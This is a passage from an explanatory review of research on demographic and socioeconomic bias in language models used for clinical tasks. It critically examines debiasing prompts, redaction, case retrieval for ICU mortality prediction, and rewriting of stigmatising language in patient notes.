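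Ten repeats are enough to establish the largest changes. Gemini's correct diagnoses for the low-status patient rose from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. Sonnet's fell from 3 out of 10 to 0 out of 10, which the researchers describe as a paradoxical worsening. But a standard test for small samples (Fisher's exact test) gives that change a p-value of about 0.21. The instruction clearly did not help Sonnet diagnose this patient, but the drop may be due to chance.

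The larger problem, which more repeats would not fix, is that each task used only one case, so the results may not carry over to other cases. The two versions also differed in sex, nationality, occupation and appearance, so the gap cannot be put down to socioeconomic status alone. Sex could matter for a medical reason, because normal test results leave open the possibility of functional seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but have a different cause, and doctors diagnose these more often in women. That might justify a little more doubt about epilepsy in the woman, but hardly a gap of 45 points.

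It is also unclear why the instruction worked where it did. Accuracy rose for the high-status patients too, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models reason through the case again. Bhansali and colleagues tested only one wording and did not compare it with a neutral request to think carefully.

Short vignettes may also make such instructions look more reliable than they are. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen CVs and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple test. But adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, led to differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. This study was about hiring, but real patient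 notes are also much longer and messier than a vignette.

### Three prompts for radiology cases

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested general prompting strategies, none of which mentioned race, sex or bias. The researchers took 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology*, leaving out diseases that mostly affect one sex. They wrote eight versions of each puzzle, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version, once from the images and once from a written description of them. Three radiologists marked the answers.

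The basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis. A self-consistency prompt told the model to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results. A chain-of-thought prompt told it to think step by step. The researchers ran everything three times, producing 123,552 responses, and compared accuracy between groups.

| Prompt | Comparisons | Significant differences | Expected by chance if there is no bias |
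|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96 | 10 | about 5 |
| Self-consistency | 96 | 4 | about 5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 96 | 0 | about 5 |

Overall accuracy was about the same with all three prompts. Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought may reduce bias without making diagnoses worse.

The last column makes this conclusion doubtful. The researchers counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant and did not correct for multiple comparisons, because they did not want to miss real differences in an exploratory study. With 288 comparisons, about 14 would fall below 0.05 even if race and sex made no difference, and the study found 14. The smallest p-value was 0.02, so none of the 14 would remain significant after the Holm correction that Young and Matthews used in the pain audit, even if it covered only the four or six comparisons for a single combination of model, prompt and input type.

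The drop from ten to zero is partly luck, because even a perfectly fair model should produce about five false alarms in 96 comparisons. False alarms also come in clusters, because the comparisons share data. With the self-consistency prompt, for example, Claude happened to do slightly worse on Black and Hispanic men than on Asian and White men, and this one pattern produced three of the four significant results.

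Fewer significant results do not necessarily mean smaller gaps. With the basic prompt, Claude was significantly less accurate for Asian women than for White women when it read the images, by 1.8 percentage points. With chain-of-thought, Gemini had a larger gap that was not significant, as it was 2.8 points less accurate for White women than for White men when it read the descriptions. To show that a prompt reduces bias, researchers would have to test whether the gaps shrink from one prompt to another, and Horiuchi and colleagues report no such test. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), chain-of-thought also did little to reduce bias from stigmatising wording in notes.

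Horiuchi and colleagues also suggest that clinicians can check the written reasoning for bias. Ahsan and Wallace give a reason to doubt this. They strengthened the feature for Black patients inside the Gemma models and asked the models whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, yet none of the written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

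### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant facts works only if it can identify which facts are irrelevant, and bias may distort that judgment. A model that has learned to link poverty with unreliable patients may treat dirty clothes as a clue about whether someone takes their medication.

Some background facts are relevant to diagnosis or treatment. In parts of Latin America, a tapeworm infection of the brain is a common cause of seizures, so a doctor should notice that the patient in the epilepsy vignette comes from Mexico, although her normal scan makes the infection unlikely. Her unemployment is little help in diagnosing epilepsy but may determine whether she can afford a new drug. A homeless patient may have nowhere to refrigerate insulin. A model that applied the instruction too broadly could recommend the same plan for everyone, including patients who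 couldn't follow it.

Naming the characteristics to ignore makes the instruction less ambiguous, but it risks making the model overlook real differences between groups. Wang and colleagues found that moral self-correction prompts could make models deny such differences, even when the models got the facts right without the prompt.

Telling a model that patients have equal needs does not stop it from favoring some backgrounds either. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked a version of GPT-5 to choose which of two patients should get a scarce resource, such as an early specialist appointment. The prompt stated that both had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. They estimated that the model would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical White patient 81% of the time, and a high-status professional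 over an hourly worker only 31% of the time. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem because the model had to choose and had little except background to go on, but a hospital that used a model to break ties would put it in the same position.

### Deleting the detail instead

Software can also remove a patient's characteristics before the model sees the case, as the researchers did in the triage audit to estimate the noise.

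*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared deleting race and gender from the prompt with telling the model to ignore them. It used 65 non-medical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measured in log-odds how far each answer moved from the one the model gave when race and gender were missing. A move of 3.85 on this scale raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%.

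| What the model received | GPT-4.1: average distance from the blinded answer | Qwen2.5 7B: average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Request to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions reduced some differences between groups, but moved the answers further from those the model would have given without the patient's background. Both models were also more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore race and gender. A hospital that only compared groups would miss a shift like this, which in triage could mean rating too many patients as urgent.

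The successful method was to give each model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had produced from the redacted case alone. Both models mostly adopted that answer, but they were less reliable at obtaining one themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 queried a copy in only 24% of cases, and in a third of those it left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

Deleting a patient's background from the prompt also gives researchers a baseline. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of dental X-ray assessments, compared each answer with one for a patient whose background was not stated. Adding a background changed GPT-5.4's treatment plan in 9.0% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 2.0%, though some of these changes may be noise. Horiuchi and colleagues list the lack of such a baseline as a limitation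 of their study.

The main weakness of deletion is that other details can reveal the patient's background. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls the approach "fairness through unawareness" and warns that details such as location can stand in for the ones removed. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes that Ahsan and Wallace used mentioned race. Yet when a note about a Black patient was paired with one about a white patient, a single feature inside the larger Gemma model could identify the Black patient's note about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Karvonen and Marks found something similar in anonymised CVs, where membership of a college's alumni group was enough to bring bias back.

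Deletion can also remove details the doctor needs, such as the sex of a patient with abdominal pain. A hospital could limit this harm by deleting different details for different tasks. Its software might withhold income and housing while the model works out a diagnosis, then restore them when it plans treatment. Clinicians would decide in advance which details matter for each task, instead of leaving the model to judge case by case. None of these studies tested this, and it would still leave indirect clues in the notes.

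## Showing the model past cases: intensive care and diagnosis

A debiasing instruction gives the model a rule but no example of how to follow it. Developers can also add past cases with their correct answers to the prompt. In a method called retrieval, software searches a store of cases for the closest match to each patient and copies it into the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but the prompt now contains new medical information. This makes the effect on bias harder to isolate, because the extra correct answers may improve the model's performance for reasons unrelated to fairness.

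### How CAse Prompting works

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Case Prompting to Mitigate Large Language Model Bias for ICU Mortality Prediction*, used retrieval to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They called their method CAse Prompting (CAP) and tested it on about 45,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. An open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, estimated each patient's risk of death from first-day data such as blood tests and severity scores. The researchers kept 13,546 patients for testing, of whom 14.5% died, and used the rest to build the store of past cases:

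1. They ran the model on the other patients with a plain prompt and collected its mistakes, both the deaths it missed and the survivors it expected to die.
2. They copied each of these cases and changed one demographic characteristic. GPT-4 then compared the model's outputs for the original and the copy, and judged whether bias had contributed to the mistake.
3. They stored a small selection of the flagged cases, chosen to cover the main clinical variations, each with its clinical features, demographic group, true outcome and type of bias.
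4. For each new patient, the software looked for stored cases that matched on at least two demographic characteristics (out of sex, age group and race) and had a clinical similarity score of at least 0.8.
5. It added the most similar of these cases to the prompt, including the outcome and the type of bias.

The similarity score is a weighted cosine similarity. If *xᵢ* is the new patient's value for measurement *i*, *cᵢ* the stored patient's value and *wᵢ* the weight given to that measurement, the usual formula is

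*similarity = Σ wᵢxᵢcᵢ / (√Σ wᵢxᵢ² × √Σ wᵢcᵢ²)*

The score is 1 when the two patients' values are in the same proportions, even if one patient is much sicker. For example, a patient with scaled values of 0.3 and 0.4 gets a score of 1 when compared with a patient at 0.6 and 0.8. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues lowered the score when a measurement fell in different clinical ranges for the two patients, such as normal for one and dangerous for the other.

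The flagging in step 2 is less reliable than it looks, because a difference between a case and its copy may only be noise. GPT-4 was also an odd choice of judge, since its diagnoses had varied with the patient's race in the study by Zack and colleagues.

### Two measures of ranking

The main results are changes in AUROC and AUPRC, which measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

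AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) depends more on the patients ranked at highest risk. Precision is the share of patients flagged as likely to die who do die. One common way to calculate AUPRC is to go down the ranking from the highest risk, work out the precision at each death, and take the average. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients who died, which was 0.145 here.

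The example below ranks six patients, two of whom died. Moving either of those two up one place raises AUROC by the same amount, but AUPRC rises far more when the move is at the top of the ranking.

| Patients from highest to lowest predicted risk | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| lived, died, lived, lived, died, lived | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| died, lived, lived, lived, died, lived | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| lived, died, lived, died, lived, lived | 0.63 | 0.50 |

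*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that this holds in general and can matter for fairness. If deaths are much more common in one group, that group's patients fill the top of the list, so the corrections that raise AUPRC most tend to be within that group. In one of the paper's simulations, choosing changes by AUPRC improved the ranking for the group with more positive cases and worsened it for the other group. So a large rise in overall AUPRC is not evidence that every group benefited.

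### What changed with each prompt

Zhang and colleagues compared four prompts. The baseline only described the task. The second added an instruction not to base predictions on characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and the third combined this with step-by-step reasoning. The fourth, CAP, added the past case.

| Prompt | AUROC | AUPRC | Deaths the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.806 | 0.497 | 72.5% |
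| Fairness instruction | 0.791 | 0.479 | 70.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.785 | 0.475 | 63.2% |
| Past case (CAP) | 0.873 | 0.694 | 85.0% |

The fairness instruction made the ranking slightly worse, perhaps because age does affect the risk of dying in intensive care. CAP made it much better. With CAP, the model did slightly better than XGBoost (AUROC 0.866), a conventional prediction program that the researchers had trained on more than 31,000 patients. That is a surprisingly large gain from adding one case to the prompt, so other researchers should try to reproduce it.

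For fairness, the main measure was the false alarm rate, the share of survivors whom the model expected to die.

| Survivors | Baseline | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Past case (CAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 19.1% | 11.9% | 17.0% |
| Aged 60 or over | 32.3% | 35.5% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
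| White | 25.1% | 30.9% | 22.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 27.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| Other race | 33.6% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that CAP cut disparities by sex and race by more than 90%. The gap between men and women did fall by that much, from 8.3 percentage points to 0.3, as did the gap between White and Black patients, from 5.8 to 0.5. Both changes are too large to be due to chance with this many patients. The gap between White patients and those of other races fell from 8.4 points to 2.2, but the plain fairness instruction had already reduced it to 2.3. The gap between White and Asian patients grew from 0.8 points to 3.1, although the test included only 154 Asian patients, so the increase amounts to a few patients.

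The age gap fell only from 18.0 points to 12.6, and some of the remaining gap is probably warranted. Older patients die more often, so even a good model will predict a high risk of death for many older patients who survive.

The gap between White and Black patients closed because the model made more mistakes about Black patients. Their false alarm rate rose by 5.5 points, while the rate for White patients barely changed. If Black patients died about as often as everyone else, the model wrongly predicted death for roughly 100 more Black survivors. Such a mistake could lead to closer monitoring, but it could also lead doctors to bring up stopping treatment too early. Step-by-step reasoning produced fewer false alarms than CAP in every group but missed many more deaths.

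The results on missed deaths are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define their fairness measure as the difference in missed deaths between groups, but the figures they give for it are differences in false alarms. CAP detected more deaths overall, but the published figures do not show whether it did so equally for Black and White patients.

The figures for CAP also conflict with each other. Its overall results imply a false alarm rate of 23.6%, but the rates given for men and women are 25.9% and 25.6%, and the overall rate has to lie between them. The figures for the other three prompts are consistent in this respect. The CAP results may come from two different runs or two different sets of patients.

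### Fairer reasoning or extra answers?

Zhang and colleagues think CAP works by correcting biased reasoning, but it could improve predictions even if bias had nothing to do with the original mistakes. The added case shows the model how a similar patient fared. Because every stored case is one the model got wrong, it is also a hint that the model's usual answer for such patients is mistaken.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare CAP with versions of the same prompt that contain a random case, a similar case without the bias label, or a similar mistake that GPT-4 had judged unbiased. Zhang and colleagues made none of these comparisons.

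Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, ran this kind of control on an earlier retrieval method that was not designed to reduce bias. They used 14,164 records of cancer patients from the same database and had models predict death within 90 days of leaving hospital. The main model, Qwen3-8B, was given each patient's discharge summary either alone or after five past cases with their outcomes. These cases were either the five most similar patients or five random ones.

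Showing the model similar patients worked no better than showing it random ones. The AUROCs differed by 0.006, and the whole confidence interval for the difference lay within the equivalence margin the researchers had chosen. Both kinds of example made the ranking worse than the patient's summary alone, by 0.034 for similar patients and 0.043 for random ones. A better search method recovered about half of this loss. Examples also made the ranking worse with a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, the model used for CAP.

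The examples did improve accuracy, from 75.1% with the summary alone to 82.8% with similar patients and 82.7% with random ones, but predicting survival for everyone would have scored 83.6%. Without examples, the model predicted that 36% of patients would die, and with examples it predicted 18%, when 16% actually died. Raising the risk score needed to count as a prediction of death increased accuracy to 86.5% without any examples.

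The model also gave the new patient a higher risk when more of the example patients had died, even when those patients were chosen at random. The outcomes of similar patients were somewhat informative, but less so than the new patient's own summary, which the model gave less weight when the prompt included examples. The length of the prompt may also have contributed, since adding five summaries increased it from about 2,700 tokens to 16,000.

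A smaller study found the same tendency in a newer model. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain. With added examples, all of patients who had died, the model's false alarm rate rose from 44% to 62% and its AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.861.

Zhan and colleagues' results show that the outcomes in the examples can move a model's predictions by themselves, and the CAP study did not rule this out as the reason for its smaller gaps. The results do not refute CAP, however. CAP adds one short case instead of five long summaries, and its AUROC rose, which would not happen if the model had only started predicting death more or less often for everyone. Zhan and colleagues also note that in the original study of the method they tested, examples improved a larger model's AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813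 for patients with a type of brain tumour.

### Matching on race while telling the model to ignore it

CAP instructs the model not to use race, but its software uses race to choose the case that the model sees. For example, a Black woman and a White woman might both be 70 and have identical test results. A stored case about a 65-year-old Black man can be used for the Black woman, because race and age group both match, but not for the White woman, because only the age group matches. The two women may therefore get different predictions even if the model follows the instruction.

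This could also explain how the gaps closed. If the cases available for Black patients more often ended in death, they would raise both the predicted risk and the number of false alarms for Black patients as a group. This would be much like setting a different cut-off for each race. Some people would accept that as a way to equalise error rates, but it conflicts with the standard that a patient's race should not change the answer. Counting the deaths among the stored cases for each group would help test this explanation, as would running CAP without the demographic filter. A counterfactual test of the finished system would show how often race changes its predictions. Zhang and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to build the store but do not report using them to test CAP.

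One of their own examples shows the model using race openly. For a White man of 65, the model with CAP lowered the predicted risk of death from 0.55 to 0.45, citing a tendency to overestimate risk in "non-white populations", which did not apply to him. In another example, the baseline model treated being young and female as good signs for a Black woman of 52. With CAP, the model dropped this reasoning. That change alone should have raised her predicted risk, but the risk fell from 0.32 to 0.22.

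The researchers also compared the factors that the model listed as most important for each group. With CAP, the lists for Black and White patients had a similarity of 0.999, but the baseline had already scored 0.995. Ahsan and Wallace found that a model can rely on race without mentioning it, so such lists are also weak evidence.

Another option is to balance the examples across groups instead of matching them to the patient. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, using a model that diagnosed glaucoma, an eye disease, from eye scans. The largest difference in accuracy between ethnic groups was 13.2 percentage points without examples, 15.0 with the eight most similar past cases, and 6.4 with eight cases balanced by demographic group and diagnosis.

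But the gap between racial groups was larger with balanced examples (7.1 points) than with similar ones (4.2). Averaged over gender, race and ethnicity, the gap was 5.8 points with balanced examples and 6.1 with random ones, so balancing reduced the gap only slightly. The paper also labels the same set of results as "similar examples" in one place and "balanced examples" in another, so at least one label is probably wrong.

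### Retrieving expert diagnoses

Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, used retrieval for diagnosis. They built an agentic workflow, a series of steps in which a language model uses tools such as web search. First, the model DeepSeek V3 searched the web and drafted a list of possible diagnoses. Then it searched a knowledge base of real cases with expert-written diagnosis lists and combined what it found with the draft. The researchers told it to give the knowledge base 90% of the weight and the draft 10%.

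The researchers tested the workflow on 10 of the 19 teaching cases that Zack and colleagues had used with GPT-4. They ran each case ten times with each of four racial labels. They recorded where the experts' top three diagnoses appeared in the model's list of ten, and gave a missing diagnosis a rank of 11. Comparing each pair of racial groups within each case produced 60 p-values.

| | DeepSeek V3 alone | With the workflow |
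|---|---|---|
| Mean p-value | 0.786 | 0.821 |
| Median p-value | 0.883 | 1.000 |
| Comparisons with p below 0.05 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Mean difference between groups | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Xing and Gouliev treat higher p-values as a sign of less bias. However, a p-value does not measure the size of a difference, as the American Statistical Association notes in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, quoted in Nuzzo, 2020). It also depends on the amount of data, so testing a model less can make it look fairer. Suppose a model finds the right diagnosis in 8 of 10 runs for White patients and 5 of 10 for Black patients. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.35. If the model is right in 80 of 100 runs for White patients and 50 of 100 for Black patients, the gap is still 30 percentage points, but the p-value is below 0.0001.

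A model can also get a high p-value when its answers are bad. If it missed every diagnosis for every patient, all groups would have a rank of 11 and there would be no difference to detect. If race made no difference and the ranks varied freely, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of about 0.5, so a mean of 0.8 does not indicate less bias than a mean of 0.5. Higher means occur when many of the ranks are tied, so the rise from 0.786 to 0.821 may only show that the workflow gave more uniform answers.

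The study's other results show that the score can be misleading. GPT-4.1 had no comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, while Meta's Llama 3.3 had four. Yet GPT-4.1 would count as the more biased of the two by this score, because its mean p-value was lower (0.615 against 0.663).

The mean difference between groups is a better measure, and it fell. But it was already small, at about a quarter of a place if it is measured in ranks. This is partly because Xing and Gouliev had picked DeepSeek V3 as the least biased of five models. They give no confidence interval for the change.

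Another problem is that the knowledge base may have contained the test cases. The only real cases with expert diagnosis lists that the study describes are the 19 teaching cases, and Xing and Gouliev do not state that they removed the 10 used for testing. If those cases were included, the workflow could find the experts' answer to the case it was working on and copy it for every racial label. The differences between groups would then shrink without any change in how the model reasons about race. The median p-value of 1.000 fits this explanation but does not prove it.

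In a hospital, the knowledge base would have no list of expert diagnoses for a new patient. A fair test would therefore remove each case from the knowledge base before running the workflow on it. It would also report how often the workflow found the experts' diagnoses for each racial group, which Xing and Gouliev leave for future work.

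## Removing stigmatising language from patient notes

Debiasing instructions and past cases leave any slanted wording in the patient's own note unchanged. One possible remedy is to rewrite the note in neutral language before the model uses it. In *Artificial Intolerance*, published in May 2026, Huang, Zhou and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this and found it helped less than giving the model more time to reason.

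They studied stigmatising language, meaning wording that makes a patient seem dishonest, at fault or unlikeable. They divided it into three kinds:

| Kind | What the wording does | Neutral | Stigmatising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Suggests the patient's account may be untrue | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | Treats missed care as a personal failing | "declined a referral" | "refused a referral" |
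| Maligning | Insults or stereotypes the patient | "spent yesterday afternoon with friends" | "was hanging out with friends outside McDonald's" |

### The Johns Hopkins experiment

Clinical experts wrote one neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no test can confirm). For each note, the researchers prepared 21 stigmatising replacements, seven of each of three kinds. Five versions of the note mixed the three kinds and contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 replacements. Another nine contained 1, 4 or 7 replacements of a single kind. With the neutral note, this made 15 versions per condition.

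Each version came in 128 variants with different names, ages, genders and races. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so their variants differed in sexual orientation instead of race. The researchers ran nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on every variant, which gave 69,120 treatment decisions. They turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available.

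For each note, the model chose one of four actions, and the researchers scored the choice from 0 to 100:

| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease, severe pain | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity, knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
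| Cirrhosis, swollen legs | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid, or also refer for transplant assessment | All three |
| Fibromyalgia, difficulty working | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or also complete forms for workplace adjustments | All three |

The main result was how far a model's average score fell between the neutral note and a stigmatising version.

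### How much the wording mattered

All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence changed the decisions significantly, and adding more increased the effect. Sentences expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Among the conditions, scores fell most for fibromyalgia, perhaps because the models had few test results to weigh against the suspicion in the note. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their decisions most, and GLM-5.0 least.

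The result for one sentence is the most relevant to real notes. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 sections of outpatient notes in California for 251 stigmatising terms. About a quarter of the finished sections contained at least one, and those sections typically had about one term per 200 words. The Johns Hopkins notes were roughly 250 words long, so a version with 21 replacements was far more stigmatising than most real notes.

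However, a statistically significant effect can be small. Each version of the notes received 4,608 answers across the nine models and four conditions, enough for even a small shift to be significant. Those answers also cover only four cases, and the same phrases might have a larger or smaller effect in other notes.

Wording had a much larger effect on treatment than the patient's stated name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. This is consistent with audits, such as the pain audit, that find little effect of stated race or sex. The comparison between wording and demographics is somewhat uneven, because the researchers changed up to 21 phrases but only a few demographic details.

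Wording can still produce racial differences in treatment if clinicians write about some groups more harshly. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (2022) reports stigmatising terms in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes, a much lower rate than in the California notes, partly because its list of terms was narrower. The terms appeared more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, so a model that ignored the word "Black" could still recommend less treatment for Black patients. A counterfactual test that changed only the stated race would miss this, because both copies of the note would contain the same stigmatising wording.

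### Whether less treatment is worse care

Huang and colleagues gave higher scores to care that was more comprehensive or closer to what the patient wanted, but such care is not always better. The cirrhosis case is the clearest example of a low score meaning worse care. The blood results in the note give a score of about 16 on MELD, a standard measure of how severe liver disease is, and doctors usually consider a transplant referral from about 15. The patient has also not drunk alcohol for 18 months, so they could lose a chance at a transplant if a model only stresses following treatment.

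The sickle cell case is less clear. Ketorolac alone would probably be too little for someone in severe pain who already takes opioids every day. But the hydromorphone dose that scores 100 is four times the one that scores 50, and a later entry in the note describes the patient as asleep, though easy to wake. Sleepiness can be a sign of too much opioid, so a careful doctor might prefer the smaller dose. The patient with knee pain asked for an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon, but scans of middle-aged knees often find damage that is not causing the pain.

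An average score also doesn't show which decisions changed. A 10-point drop could mean that one patient in ten went from the most intensive option to the least, or that one in five went from the most intensive to a middle one. The first would usually be more serious.

A model can be at fault even if the less intensive option is the right one. If two notes contain the same facts, the advice should be the same, and "declined" and "refused" describe the same event. The vital signs and laboratory results were identical in every version, but some of the replacements changed other facts:

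- The neutral sickle cell note describes a patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". In the stigmatising version, the patient "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early".
- The neutral version explains that severe pain made the physical examination difficult. The other calls the patient uncooperative.
- One fibromyalgia patient hopes that medication will make exercise possible, while the other refuses to exercise without it.

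Frequently running out of oxycodone is a reason to look more closely at a patient's prescriptions, but it does not justify leaving severe pain untreated. Differences in information may therefore explain some of the drop in scores, though the published results do not show how much. Repeating the experiment with only pairs like "declined" and "refused" would measure the effect of tone alone.

### Extra reasoning and self-rewriting

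Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. For each condition, they used only the model whose treatment score had fallen most: DeepSeek V3.1 for sickle cell disease, Qwen 3.5 for obesity, Gemini 3 Flash for cirrhosis and Llama 4 for fibromyalgia.

The first remedy was to raise the model's reasoning setting to high or maximum, so that it worked through the case at length before choosing a treatment. The note still contained all the stigmatising language, but the model had more opportunity to weigh the symptoms and test results.

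The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note:

1. The researchers told the model to act as a physician with expertise in clinical communication, and gave it definitions of blame, doubt and maligning.
2. The model rewrote the note in neutral language. The prompt told it to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing new.
3. The same model then read its own version instead of the original and chose a treatment.

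More reasoning reduced the drop in treatment scores, but the scores still fell as the number of stigmatising phrases rose. The extra reasoning helped much less with the most heavily stigmatised notes, and hardly at all with those about cirrhosis. Rewriting the note helped less than reasoning did.

The researchers also asked the models ten questions from a scale that measures clinicians' attitudes, including how much they respected the patient and how likely the patient was to exaggerate. Stigmatising language made the answers more negative in all nine models, and neither remedy improved them much. It is unclear what these answers mean for care, because a model has to answer the question about respect even if nothing like respect affects its treatment decisions.

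The researchers tested only the worst-affected models, so it is hard to know how well the remedies would work on others. They might have worked better on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which this part of the study left out. Because the researchers used a different model for each condition, the poor result in cirrhosis could be due to the case or to Gemini.

### Why rewriting may have helped so little

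Huang and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at recognising stigmatising language but are still influenced by it. This would explain why a note rewritten by a model still led to less treatment. But the researchers did not test recognition directly, for example by asking each model to mark the stigmatising phrases.

Other researchers have tested whether models can recognise biased language, with mixed results. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) asked models to label short passages from maternity notes as stigmatising, flattering or neutral. They measured performance with the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect labelling. Labelling every passage neutral would have scored about 0.23.

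Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.34 when it judged the passage unaided. When the researchers told it which word to judge, the score rose to 0.78, and better instructions with worked examples raised it to 0.84. This suggests the model could often judge a suspicious word once someone pointed it out, but was poor at finding such words itself. The rewriting prompt in the Johns Hopkins study defined the three kinds of language but did not point out any phrases in the note.

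*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two smaller Llama models on 3,643 notes. With a one-sentence instruction and no examples, the models caught between 2% and 18% of the stigmatising notes. When the prompt included six examples, the larger model caught up to 94%, but it also flagged more than half of the neutral notes. A system that rewrote every note flagged this way would alter many neutral ones.

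Fine-tuning gave much better results, at least on familiar kinds of notes. Landi and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on maternity notes, but between 0.51 and 0.68 on notes from other specialties at another hospital. *Detecting Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes with Large Language Models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with intensive-care notes, with 97.9% accuracy on data from outside the training set. Language models can therefore learn to recognise this language. The low scores without training came from models older or smaller than most of the nine in the Johns Hopkins study, so they are only weak evidence about those nine.

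Recognising stigmatising language may not prevent its influence either. In an earlier Johns Hopkins experiment, more than 400 medical students and junior doctors read either a neutral or a stigmatising note about a man with sickle cell disease. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018), even those who recognised the language as stigmatising were more likely to think badly of him and treat his pain less aggressively. A model might also detect the slant in a note and still be affected by it, which could be why extra reasoning helped only partly.

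Factual differences between the notes could also explain why rewriting performed poorly. If the original note describes the patient as "uncooperative", the model cannot write that severe pain made the examination difficult, because the prompt forbids adding information. Even a perfect rewrite, with every stigmatising phrase removed, would therefore differ from the experts' neutral note and could lead to a lower treatment score.

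### Testing the explanation

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having a different model and a clinician who had not seen the neutral originals each rewrite the stigmatising notes under the same rules. The model under test would then choose treatments from each version. If it recommended more treatment after reading the clinician's version than after reading its own, its rewriting was at fault. If both versions led to equally low scores, the missing facts would be the more likely cause.

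*See Me, Believe Me* (Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, 2024) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4o mini rewrote excerpts from 24 intensive-care notes to remove stigmatising language. Gemini 2.0 Flash assessed the patients from the original and rewritten versions. It described patients' needs as urgent more often after the rewriting, but its diagnoses and its assessments of whether the patient was to blame stayed the same. The added urgency is not clearly an improvement, because nearly all intensive-care patients need urgent treatment. The experiment also had no neutral originals for comparison, so it could not measure how much of the bias the rewriting removed.

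The rewriting was unreliable. GPT-4o mini often kept or introduced words from the researchers' list of problem terms, and in one note it dropped the fact that the patient was unemployed. Simple find-and-replace rules also caused an error. In a note about a patient who "reports taking" an antibiotic two weeks earlier, they changed the phrase to "has been taking", which made it unclear whether the treatment had ended.

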